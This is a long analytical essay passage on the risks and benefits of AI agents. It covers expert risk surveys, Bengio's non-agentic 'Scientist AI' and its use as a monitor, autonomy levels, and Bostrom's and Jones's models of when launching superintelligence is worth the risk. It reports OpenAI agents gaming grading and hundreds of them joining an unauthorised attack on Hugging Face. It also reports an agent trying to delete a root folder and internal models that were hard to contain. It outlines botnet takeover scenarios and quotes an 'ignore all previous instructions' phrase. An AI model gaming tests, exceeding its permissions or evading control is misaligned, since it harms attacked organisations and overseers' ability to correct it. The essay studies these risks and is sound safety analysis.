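The three findings can all be true. Employers who expect AI to do more of the work may stop replacing juniors who leave, which would hurt new graduates long before it showed up in total employment. However, none of these studies separates agents from chatbots, and they mostly cover the period before agents could do much paid work. So they are a poor guide to what happens if agents can do 41% or 80% of freelance projects.

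### How small failures could become catastrophic

These job losses and break-ins fall far short of a catastrophe. The argument that agents could cause one depends on how their failures might grow.

The speed at which agents act is part of the danger. More than 50 agents joined the message board within a few hours of the first post, and once one agent had found a way into Hugging Face, hundreds were using it within hours. Bengio and colleagues had warned in early 2026 that agents leave people fewer chances to step in before a failure does harm.

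Copies of an agent may also make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose 1,000 clerks each have a 1% chance of making some dangerous mistake on a given day. If they err independently, about ten will make it, and the chance that 50 or more do is negligible. Now suppose they are replaced with 1,000 copies of one agent that all face the same situation each day and respond in the same way. The average is still ten mistakes a day, but on about 99 days in 100 no copy makes the mistake, and on the remaining day all 1,000 do. Precautions that can cope with ten failures may be useless against a thousand. Real copies are less uniform than this. For example, some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack that hundreds of others joined.

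People can misuse agents that are not misaligned. A criminal or a government could deliberately direct a group of agents to do what OpenAI's agents did without instructions. OpenAI expects other models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach comparable abilities soon. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, and no company can switch off that copy.

If AI does AI research, new generations of models could arrive sooner, and people would have less time to find and fix each one's faults before it began work on the next. An agent that cheats on a test of its hacking skills might also cheat when checking whether its successor is safe.

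Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a group of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers under common control), and that the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. If the length of tasks that agents can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about threefold in six months and tenfold in twelve, so a large jump in ability is plausible.

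But Amodei's forecast holds misalignment constant while capability grows. The sandbox results suggest that misalignment can fall, at least on the behaviour that developers are trying to remove. Network defenders will also have better agents. Amodei describes what a group of agents could do by some time between March and September 2027, but he doesn't say how likely a group is to try.

An internet-wide botnet would be a disaster, but people could probably recover from it. It would become an existential catastrophe only if it led to something far worse, such as agents that keep control of vital systems and defeat every attempt to remove them, or that help someone make a weapon capable of killing most of humanity. Bengio and colleagues judged in early 2026 that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to cause a lasting loss of control, though they were improving in relevant areas. By August,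 OpenAI was calling its own incident a "warning shot" and saying that current models made loss-of-control incidents possible. OpenAI didn't claim that such an incident would be irreversible, and no agent has yet done anything that people couldn't stop.

### Estimates of the probability

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of AI researchers on this question, polled 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences and journals. The median answer was 5% when respondents were asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". It was 10% when others were asked, in different wording, for the probability that this would happen because humans were unable to control advanced AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Although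 different people answered the two questions, the higher median for the narrower event suggests that many respondents had no settled number in mind.

Respondents' answers also varied widely. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. But 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, so many of the optimists still saw a substantial risk.

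Professional forecasters have given much lower figures. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 specialists and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions about politics and economics. In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023), the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates barely converged.

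The superforecasters' record is a reason to take their numbers seriously, but they earned it on questions that resolve within a year or two, and nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. The specialists know the technology better, but people who fear AI may be more likely to choose a career studying its risks. Both surveys also took place before agents could do a week's worth of programming work or attack a company in a group of 700. The surveys are evidence of how far apart informed people were in 2022 and 2023, but finding out what they think now would require new ones. People also disagree about whether to base decisions on such numbers.

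Some well-informed people have become more worried since. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, estimated in *My views on "doom"* (2023) that there was a 22% chance of an AI takeover, and an 11% chance that most people would die because of one. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He gave no percentage, so it is unclear how much his estimate has changed, but the three-year timeframe is new. His reason is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

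Developers' official assessments are much less alarming. After the incidents, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty.

Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI seem less confident. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. The report doesn't show what share of the staff agree, since it isn't a survey, but these employees have worked with models that outside forecasters haven't seen.

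## Could we have the benefits without the agency?

Agents could be better than having no AI and still be the wrong choice. In the invoice example, the agent was better for the wholesaler than no agent, but worth $8,000 a year less than a chatbot and a clerk. If AI that only answers, predicts or advises could provide most of the benefits at much less risk, agents would be the wrong choice on a larger scale too. People were debating whether such AI could do this long before companies began selling today's agents.

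### Tools, agents and services

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known early proposal for AI without agency in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of an organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He pointed out that a "tool" and an agent can both calculate which action would best achieve some aim. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool shows it to a person, along with the reasons and the alternatives. His example was Google Maps, which finds a route but leaves a person to drive it.

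Limiting AI to giving advice is only safe if people can judge the advice. A driver will notice if a navigation app's route goes through a lake. Someone given 10,000 lines of code or the formula for a new molecule can't check it so easily, and may approve it because the last hundred suggestions worked.

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete tools for two reasons. First, a tool has to wait for a person to act on its advice, so a company that lets the software act gets results faster and more cheaply. Second, agents learn better. An agent can choose which data to look at, which experiment to run and how long to keep thinking, which improves even its answers to questions.

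The commercial prediction has come true, since the leading AI companies all sell agents. But it only describes what customers will buy, and prices don't include the risks that a product creates for everyone else. Some AI developers also expect agents to matter for learning. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), suggests that if developers run out of good training data, models could learn from data they generate by acting in simulations and the real world. It also names large groups of agents as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence.

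In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed instead using many AI services, each with a limited task, budget and deadline. He argued that together they could do everything a superintelligent agent could, including designing new services, without any of them having long-term goals. At the wholesaler, one service would match payments to invoices, another would draft letters, and a manager would decide what to send.

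But someone has to connect the services, and a set of connected services that pursues a goal over many steps is itself an agent. The attack on Hugging Face also gives reason for caution about relying on narrow tasks, because each of OpenAI's agents had its own task and hundreds of them still worked together. However, their training had rewarded passing tests by any means, and Drexler's services would not need such training.

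### What a "Scientist AI" would compute

Karnofsky and Drexler didn't explain how to train a highly intelligent system that has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way. It argues that an AI can escape human control only if it has intelligence, goals and the means to act. The paper's "Scientist AI" would be very intelligent but have no goals, and it could only report probabilities.

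The design has two parts. A "world model" produces theories about what caused the observed data, and gives each theory a weight:

weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true

The theories that count most are therefore short and fit the data well. An "inference machine" then answers questions by averaging over the theories, once their weights have been scaled to add up to 1:

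P(answer | question) = sum over all theories of: weight × P(answer | question, theory)

Suppose two theories explain the data on a new drug equally well. One is 100 bits long and implies a 2% risk of liver damage. The other is 103 bits long and implies a 90% risk. Each extra bit halves a theory's weight, so the shorter theory gets eight times the weight of the longer one, or 8/9 against 1/9. A Scientist AI averages the two predictions using these weights and reports a risk of 8/9 × 2% + 1/9 × 90%, or about 12%. A system that used only the theory with the most weight would report 2%. The averaging makes a Scientist AI cautious when a dangerous possibility is less likely but still plausible.

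No computer can go through every theory, so a neural network has to approximate the sum. Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to get closer to the one correct answer as computing power increases. They acknowledge that researchers have so far tried these methods only on short theories in narrow fields.

The system also needs to learn from human writing without copying human motives. Ordinary language models learn to continue text as a person would, and people lie, flatter and try to protect themselves. A Scientist AI would record most text only as a fact about who said what, and estimate separately whether it was true. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to build the system, gives the example of a user who types "ignore all previous instructions". A Scientist AI would record only that someone wrote those words.

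### Why it should have no goals

The main safeguard is in the training. OpenAI's agents learned to cheat because cheating earned rewards. A Scientist AI would get no reward for anything that happened after it gave an answer, because its training would measure only how well its probabilities fit a fixed set of data. LawZero illustrates the risk this avoids with a Brazil footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose, then plays badly to make the prediction come true. Training gives a predictor no incentive to learn this trick if it never includes events that the predictor's answers could influence.

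The 2025 design also keeps no memory between questions, so it can't carry a plan from one to the next. Users can ask what would happen if nobody ever read the answer, which rules out self-fulfilling predictions. The design gives longer theories less weight, and a hidden agenda makes a theory longer. Ten extra bits of agenda would cut a theory's weight by a factor of 1,024.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turn the argument into a formula:

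P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any training score, out of all possible predictors with that score. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a predictor could cause serious harm only by underestimating danger in many answers in a coordinated way, which would hardly ever happen by chance. They expect C to be small because training never rewards such a pattern. But the theorem assumes that R and C are small rather than proving it, and nobody has measured either for a real system.

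Training an AI to be honest is also hard. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes true answers from honest ones, which report what the AI considers most probable. Developers can't see an AI's beliefs directly, so they can reward only answers they know to be true. An AI trained this way might answer differently when nobody can check its answers.

As a partial solution, Bengio's team would require the system to state its reasons as sentences, give each one a probability, and keep the probabilities consistent. Suppose it puts the chance that a supplier is bankrupt at 20%, and the chance of a late delivery at 90% if the supplier is bankrupt and 10% if not. It must then put the overall chance of a late delivery at 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. *Latent Coherence* (2026) points out that a predictor that breaks this rule gives answers that depend on how someone splits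 up the question. Checking for consistency makes it harder for the system to give a false reason for an answer, but the team concedes that the check could miss beliefs the system can't put into words.

### Guarding an agent

The same system could monitor agents. When an agent proposed an action, the Scientist AI would consider the plausible interpretations of the safety rules, estimate the probability that the action breaks at least one of them, and block the action if that probability was too high.

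It would check its own answers in a similar way. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The system estimates a 55% chance that they would. It then estimates a 30% chance that telling the user this would lead to harm, compares that with the risk of giving no answer, and withholds the prediction.

A guard like this might well have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because some of the agents wrote that their actions were probably unauthorised. It would be less reliable against harm that builds up from many innocent-looking steps. Even if it wrongly blocked only 1% of safe actions, it would interrupt an agent about five times in a job that took 500 safe actions. The guard described in the 2025 paper must also be at least as capable as the agent it watches, so checking an action might take about as much computation as choosing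 it.

Nobody has yet built a full Scientist AI. Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from donors, and the project was still under construction in November 2026, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that LawZero had about 40 staff and that its first aim was a guardrail that could be attached to other companies' models. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing power for training and testing the main components at scale. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the step that separates facts from claims, but gives no finished method for meeting them. For now, the alternatives are ordinary chatbots, specialised prediction programs and agents with tighter limits.

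### How much autonomy is too much?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, draw the line at the most autonomous systems. All four worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked the following year. They distinguish five levels by how much of a program's behaviour the AI model controls. Applied to the overdue invoices, the levels look like this:

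| Level | What the model controls | Example | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Only its own text | Drafts a reminder | Saves writing time | The text is wrong |
| Router | Which preset path the program takes | Sorts replies into "paid" and "disputed" | Saves sorting time | A reply goes down the wrong path |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and how | Looks up a customer's balance | Uses current information | It picks the wrong tool or exposes private data |
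| Multi-step agent | What to do next, and when to stop | Runs the whole campaign | Saves an afternoon | Each error leads to more |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, including new code it writes and runs | Writes its own program to collect bank records | Handles tasks nobody planned for | It gets around its developers' limits |

Mitchell and colleagues find that greater autonomy can make AI systems more efficient and more helpful to users, but also increases risks to safety, security and privacy. At the first four levels of autonomy, developers control what code the system can use, so they can block a dangerous connection in advance. At the top level, they can't foresee all the code the system might write. The researchers see "no clear benefit" in going that far. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people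 caught the mistake by checking other warning systems.

The claim about benefits looks wrong if every agent that writes and runs code counts as fully autonomous. The coding agents at Microsoft do this, and engineers who used them merged about 24% more changes. But Mitchell and colleagues also define full autonomy more narrowly, as running new code "beyond predefined constraints". An agent that tests its code in a sealed environment and waits for a person to approve the result stays within such constraints. Their position is much stronger on this definition, since OpenAI's agents gained nothing useful by breaking out, though it is difficult to make sure that the constraints hold.

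In a column in the Gulf Times, Acemoglu sets the limit at a lower level of autonomy, favoring AI that advises people over autonomous AI that decides for them. He expects autonomous AI to replace more jobs, and to deprive people of the learning and sense of purpose that come from making decisions. His point about learning has some support from the programming students who understood their own code less well after using an agent.

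His main argument is about bargaining. Suppose a part costs a supplier $60 to make and is worth $100 to a manufacturer. Two people might settle on $80, which leaves each side $20 better off. A manufacturer's agent trained never to give way could insist on $61 and take nearly the whole gain. If the supplier has an agent trained the same way that insists on $99, there is no deal and neither side gains. A human with an AI adviser might get the same aggressive advice, but could still back down.

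This is a real danger, but it comes from agents being unable to compromise, and they don't have to be built that way. A company could instruct its agent to accept any reasonable split. Companies also don't need AI to refuse to bargain, since supermarkets already do so by charging fixed prices.

### Which benefits need an AI that acts?

The benefits claimed for agents depend on action to very different degrees.

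Mathematical proofs and physics calculations require the least agency. People supply the question, and the answer is text that they or a proof checker can verify. Today's systems for this work take many steps and run programs, but they don't need to change anything outside their own computer. GPT-6 Astra solved 46 of the 50 physics problems without access to the web.

Finding cures for diseases may not need much agency either. Amodei imagines AI biologists running their own research. Bengio and colleagues (2025) instead describe a cycle in which the AI proposes theories and picks the experiment most likely to show which is right, and people run the experiment. Programs that predict the shapes of proteins already help biologists without acting as agents.

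Trials also limit how much time agents could save compared with non-agentic systems. In the earlier example, agents that made discovery ten times faster cut the time to a new drug from 12 years to 8.4. If a non-agentic system made discovery only five times faster, the total would be 8.8 years, about five months longer. Agents might still find more drugs in the same time, which could matter more than the delay.

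Programming needs more action, because a programmer has to run code to find out whether it works. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-assisted project that translated a program of about 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks. That would be impossible if a person had to approve every edit. But the agent can do this work in a sealed environment, and people can inspect the result before anyone uses it.

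For office work like chasing invoices, the benefit depends almost by definition on the AI taking action. The customer is paying to hand over the job, and a person who still has to carry out each step saves little time.

Some of the work of defending against cyberattacks leaves time for human review, but some may not. Genewein and colleagues also report that AI found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system, and drafted repairs, which people can review at their own pace. But an attack by hundreds of agents can spread within hours, so defenders who wait for a person to approve each response may be too late.

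So the largest promised benefits, new knowledge and new medicines, seem to depend less on agency than the services that companies can sell today. This makes non-agentic AI more attractive to society than to the companies that would have to build it. But if Gwern is right that acting makes an AI better at learning, non-agentic systems might never become good enough at research to provide those benefits.

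### Putting a predictor in a loop

A non-agentic system can be used to build an agent. Suppose the wholesaler has a perfect Scientist AI, and an employee writes a short program around it. The program lists some possible actions and uses the AI to predict how likely each one is to get an invoice paid. The predictions are 30% for a polite email, 45% for a phone call and 60% for a threat to sue. The program carries out the action with the highest number, so it threatens the customer. It then adds the result to the next query and repeats. The predictor still has no goals, but the whole system now pursues one over many steps.

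Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent, deliberately or by accident, and warned that plans chosen for their chance of success could bring back the dangers of ordinary agents. Their 2026 safety argument doesn't cover agents built on the predictor or people who misuse it. LawZero reports in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that it is researching agentic versions.

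A predictor in a loop would still have advantages over current agents. Its goal would be written in a program that people can read, and the program could query the predictor about possible harm before every action. If the employee had included a question about whether a threat would damage the firm, the predictor would have no motive to hide the answer. But anyone with a copy of the predictor could leave that question out. Scientist AI therefore protects better against misalignment than against misuse, and preventing misuse would still require controlling access.

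### What developers give up

Many developers are already trying to get some of the benefits with less agency. For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 developers at IBM who build agents for customers and employees. One developer's agent tried to find and delete the root folder, which contains everything on a computer.

The developers often reduced such risks by making their products less agentic. Fifteen limited how far an agent could adapt, for example by fixing its responses in advance, and one replaced much of an agent's freedom with a "predefined workflow". Eight restricted the tools an agent could use, seven required a person to approve or revise its actions, and five gave it easier goals.

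Twelve of the 35 said that reducing risk could make the agent perform worse or do less. One said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is." Twenty-two mentioned the extra engineering work. Seventeen worried that the safeguards were unreliable, often because they used the same kind of AI as the agent they were supposed to control.

These are the opinions of developers at a single company, and Lee and colleagues didn't measure how much value the limits removed or how much harm they prevented. Limits can make a product less valuable to its buyer but better for society if they prevent enough harm to other people. Some safeguards also take away very little value. One developer designed an agent so that people could undo its actions, which leaves it free to act but makes its mistakes less harmful. That developer and one other pointed out that actions can't always be undone.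 For example, an agent can restore a deleted file if there is a copy, but it can't take back an email a customer has already read.

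## How is the expected value of going ahead calculated?

A developer who limits an agent can see how much less useful it becomes. Nobody can do this for AI far more capable than today's, so philosophers and economists have built simple models of whether to launch it. The main models concern superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, or AI powerful enough to transform the economy. The simplest versions allow only two options, launching now or never launching. Leaving out the option to wait changes the answer a good deal, but it makes it easier to see which assumptions matter.

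### Russian roulette or surgery?

Critics of AI companies often compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) instead compares it to risky surgery on a patient with severe heart disease. The patient might die during surgery, but without it the disease will probably kill them within months. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, so a world without superintelligence isn't safe for the people in it either.

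The two analogies differ in what happens to someone who declines the gamble. A person who puts the revolver down goes on living as before, while the patient still has a fatal illness. Most people alive today are in between, because they will die, but not for decades. Whether they should take the risk depends on how much longer they could live if the gamble succeeded.

Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, since global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He also assumes that if superintelligence went well, new medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of dying at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that constant risk, people would live roughly 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

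Let x be the probability that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 97%. Even at a 90% risk, life expectancy would be 140 years. This is the break-even rule G ÷ (G + L) again, with a gain of 1,360 years and a loss of 40.

Bostrom's general condition also allows for a change in the quality of life:

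x < 1 − (q0 × m1) ÷ (q1 × m0)

Here m0 is the yearly risk of death without superintelligence, and m1 is the yearly risk after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is q0 without superintelligence and q1 after the launch. People who face a constant yearly risk m live 1 ÷ m years on average, so never launching is worth q0 ÷ m0, and launching is worth (1 − x) × q1 ÷ m1. The condition holds when launching is worth more. With m0 at 1/40, m1 at 1/1,400 and no change in quality, the threshold for x is the same 97%. If life after the launch were twice as good, the threshold would rise to 98.6%.

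The number of extra years matters much more. If superintelligence added only 20 years, perhaps because ageing itself proved too hard to stop, the threshold would be 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or 33%. That is still well above the median estimate of 5% in the large survey of AI researchers. So someone who accepted the 5% and cared only about the life expectancy of people now alive would have to approve of launching even for 20 extra years.

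Bostrom doesn't recommend launching at a 97% risk. He writes that his analysis implies no particular policy, and his more elaborate models allow time for the risk to fall. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. The 97% figure is best read as showing that, if nothing else counts, a large enough benefit can justify almost any risk.

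### Applying the test to agents

Bostrom notes that there may be no single moment of launch, but he expects the same reasoning to apply to gradual deployment. The formula carries over to agents but needs different numbers, because researchers have measured nothing about agents that resembles 1,360 extra years of life. If agents led to treatments that added one year to the average person's remaining 40, the threshold would be 1 − 40 ÷ 41, or 2.4%. If they added a month, it would be 0.2%. By this test, someone who put the risk of extinction from such agents at 5% should refuse to deploy them.

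A company could fairly reply that today's agents are a step towards the larger prize, but it would then have to count the risk of every step. If reaching the prize took ten generations of agents, each with a 5% chance of causing extinction, the total risk would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Comparing each generation's 5% with a threshold meant for the total risk would make the plan look much safer than it was. Gradual deployment does, unlike a single launch, let developers stop if the evidence turns bad.

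The formula also uses 40 years on the assumption that medicine won't improve much unless someone launches superintelligence. If non-agentic AI, with people running the experiments, could extend average remaining life to 1,000 years, the highest risk worth taking to launch a superintelligent agent would fall to 1 − 1,000 ÷ 1,400, or 29%. If non-agentic AI could deliver the full 1,400 years, a launch that improved nothing else wouldn't be worth any risk. Bostrom accepts that such a medical breakthrough, including one from less advanced AI, could justify a much longer wait.

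### How much is a very long life worth?

The calculation so far treats 1,400 years of life as 35 times better than 40. Many people would disagree. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately, even though their expected years of life would be the same if they declined.

Economists represent this attitude by giving later years less weight. If a lifespan of L years has the value L^(1−γ), then γ (gamma) measures risk aversion. At γ = 0 every year counts equally, and as γ rises, each additional year adds less than the one before. Launching is then worthwhile if

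x < 1 − (40 ÷ 1,400)^(1−γ)

Studies in health economics suggest a γ between 0.15 and 0.35. Bostrom mostly uses 0.26, which lowers the threshold from 97% to about 93%. A γ of 0.8, far outside that range, would lower it to about 51%.

Someone with a γ of 0.26 would accept a chance to double their remaining life if the risk of immediate death were below 40%, while someone with a γ of 0.8 would accept it only if the risk were below 13%. Yet even the more cautious person would accept a coin flip between immediate death and 1,400 years of life. At γ = 1, the formula gives every lifespan the same value, so no risk of death is worth taking.

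A γ estimated from choices about ordinary lifespans may also be weak evidence of how people would value their thousandth year. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. That is a guess about public opinion rather than a survey result, as is the assumption that people would accept a 90% risk.

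Bostrom also considers the view that a life is more or less complete at about 70. The extra centuries would then be nearly worthless to the average person, and the case for launching would depend on a better quality of life. If the remaining 40 years became twice as good, the threshold would be 50%. Bostrom rejects the view because he thinks it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. A study of hospital patients over 80 gives him some support, since more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

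Impatience has a larger effect than a γ of 0.26. Suppose people value each year of life 3% less for every year they have to wait for it. A year of life a century from now then counts for about a twentieth of a year today, and most of the 1,400 years are further away than that. In the formula, this adds 3 percentage points to both m0 and m1:

x < 1 − (0.07% + 3%) ÷ (2.5% + 3%) ≈ 44%

Philosophers disagree about whether a society should discount lives this way. Bostrom's main results use the 3% rate, so in this respect his longer-term models are more cautious than the 97% figure suggests.

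In all of these thresholds, failure means a quick death and has a value of zero. But a misaligned AI might not kill everyone, and Bostrom notes that the tolerable chance of misalignment could then be even higher. It might also do something worse than killing people. If failure meant 1,400 years as bad as the years after a success would be good, the 97% threshold would fall to 49%.

### Growth against extinction

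In his 2023 working paper *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones starts with money instead of lifespan. He supposes AI could raise people's consumption by 10% a year, about five times the usual US growth rate, but would carry a 1% risk of extinction for every year it ran. He then asks how long people should let it run.

Whether to go ahead depends on how much people value being alive compared with being richer. Americans' choices about risk imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or about six years of average consumption at $40,000 a year. In Jones's example, another year of AI adds 10% to consumption but carries a 1% risk of death. The expected loss is 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the gain, so the AI should keep running. At a 2% risk the expected loss would be 12%, and people should switch the AI off immediately. Jones says he made up both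 risk figures, and the decision depends on which one is used.

The same rule applies if AI has a more modest effect on growth. The acceptable yearly risk of extinction is the extra growth divided by six, or about 1.7% for extra growth of 10%. If consumption rose as slowly as productivity does in Acemoglu's estimate, by about 0.07% a year, the acceptable risk would be about 0.01% a year.

Even at a 1% risk, people shouldn't run Jones's AI for ever. As they grow richer, another 10% rise in consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How soon that happens depends on a different parameter, also called γ, which measures how quickly people tire of extra consumption, not extra years.

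At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. Jones finds that people should then run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become about 55 times richer. By comparison, income per person in the United States has grown about 18-fold since 1870.

At γ = 2, well-being has an upper limit, however rich people become. People should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a total risk of about 4%. At γ = 3, they should stop after about two and a half years, when they have taken a total risk of 2%.

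Jones's second model is closer to Bostrom's, because all the danger comes at once when people adopt the AI. He compares 10% growth with the usual 2% and works out the largest risk worth taking. It is 35% when γ is very close to 1, 4.9% when γ is 2 and 1.9% when γ is 3. If AI instead made everyone infinitely rich at once, the limit would rise to 93% for a γ very close to 1, but only to 7.1% for a γ of 2 and 2.6% for a γ of 3. At these higher values, people may already be near the ceiling on how much wealth can improve their lives, so even infinite wealth would add little to offset the risk of death.

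The limit is much higher if AI also lengthens lives. If it halves the yearly risk of death from 1% to 0.5%, life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years, and the limit with 10% growth rises from 4.9% to 29% at γ = 2 and from 1.9% to 26.5% at γ = 3. Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. People trade some chance of dying now for a smaller chance of dying in every later year, and extra years don't lose their value the way extra consumption does.

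Most of the increase comes from longer lives. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year and mortality adds another 1%, so the value of future life falls by 2% a year. Halving mortality reduces this to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more. A one-off risk of 25% would cancel that gain, and extra wealth accounts for the few percentage points above 25%.

Jones and Bostrom disagree less than their headline numbers suggest. For anyone with a γ of 2 or more, economic growth by itself justifies only a small risk of extinction, but much longer lives could justify a large one. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends heavily on the medical claims, which are still forecasts.

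### When future people count

Bostrom's 2026 paper takes a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of people who exist now or will exist anyway. Haggstrom objects that this leaves out something people care about, since he himself values future generations and the calculation doesn't reflect that. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions asking the public for consent, a problem that no choice of γ can fix.

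Jones does count people who aren't born yet, but he points out another limitation of his model, which treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Bostrom's simple test does the same. Each person's risk of dying is the same either way, but if only 10% die, humanity survives and can have descendants for millions of years.

On the impersonal view, all possible future lives count, and the difference between those two cases is enormous. Bostrom made the best-known argument for this in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which considers how many people could live if humanity spread through space. Each year of delay loses a vast number of possible lives, but this is a tiny fraction of the total because the stars will last for billions of years, whereas extinction loses all of it. If a good future would last a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction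 by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years (1% of a billion).

The same author supplied the standard argument for extreme caution and, 23 years later, a prominent argument for accepting great risk. The two arguments are consistent because the 2003 paper already noted that someone who cared only about existing people would have more reason to hurry, and the 2026 paper leaves the impersonal view for later work.

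*Astronomical Waste* compares launching now with launching later, though, and the impersonal view gives a less clear answer when the alternative is never. Humanity could still destroy itself without superintelligence, for example with engineered diseases. If b is the chance of that, and a successful launch would remove the danger, launching is better when

x < 1 − (1 − b) × V0 ÷ V1

where V0 is the value of a surviving future without superintelligence and V1 is its value with it. If the two futures are equally good, x must be smaller than b, so AI has to be less dangerous than the risks it removes. With b at 5%, a 10% risk from AI is too high. But if superintelligence would make the future twice as good, the threshold rises to 52.5%, because giving it up for ever would also waste half of what humanity could have had.

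When Jones discounts the future less, the largest acceptable risk for infinite wealth falls from 7.1% to 3.1% at γ = 2, since there is more future to lose. If AI also halves mortality, the limit rises to 91%. That figure assumes a constant birth rate, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example, Jones fixes the number of births each year. Doubling everyone's lifespan would then double the population, and someone who valued every life equally would accept a risk of up to 50%.

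### Does faster progress bring the end closer?

The philosopher Toby Ord shows that the value of advancing progress depends on what eventually ends human history, which the usual case for progress leaves out. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, he imagines moving all progress forward by one year, including science, the economy and moral attitudes. Economists usually assume that this helps everyone who comes later, since life keeps getting better and people reach each improvement sooner.

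Suppose humanity has five years left, and the quality of life in those years will be 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 15. Advancing progress by a year means skipping the year at level 1. If an asteroid will end everything on a fixed date, humanity still has five years, but they are now 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, for a total of 20. If humanity will instead die from a technology that it discovers at the end of the year at level 5, it now discovers that technology a year earlier. The years are then 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the total falls to 14. People reach the good years sooner but don't get any more of them, and they lose the year they skipped.

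Ord's argument shows that a record of past improvements can't settle whether speeding up progress is good, because the record contains no information about whether progress also brings forward the end of human history. He doesn't claim that progress is bad, and his argument doesn't show that stagnation would be better. He adds that progress could lengthen human history by protecting people from natural disasters, but he thinks the natural risk of extinction is low and that progress seems to be adding larger risks.

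AI agents speed up some kinds of progress more than others. Ord calls a change in the balance between kinds of progress "differential progress", and it can be good even if faster progress in general is bad. Agents that mostly sped up vaccine development or network defence would be an example of the good kind. But the biggest speedup on record is in AI research, which brings both benefits and more dangerous capabilities closer. Nobody has measured a comparable speedup in the institutions that would have to control those capabilities.

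### Would AI minds count too?

The argument in *Astronomical Waste* works best for a disaster such as an asteroid impact, which would leave no civilisation behind. After an AI takeover, the AIs would remain and might build a civilisation of their own. Some contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do the most good with limited resources, argue that this possibility weakens the usual case for delay.

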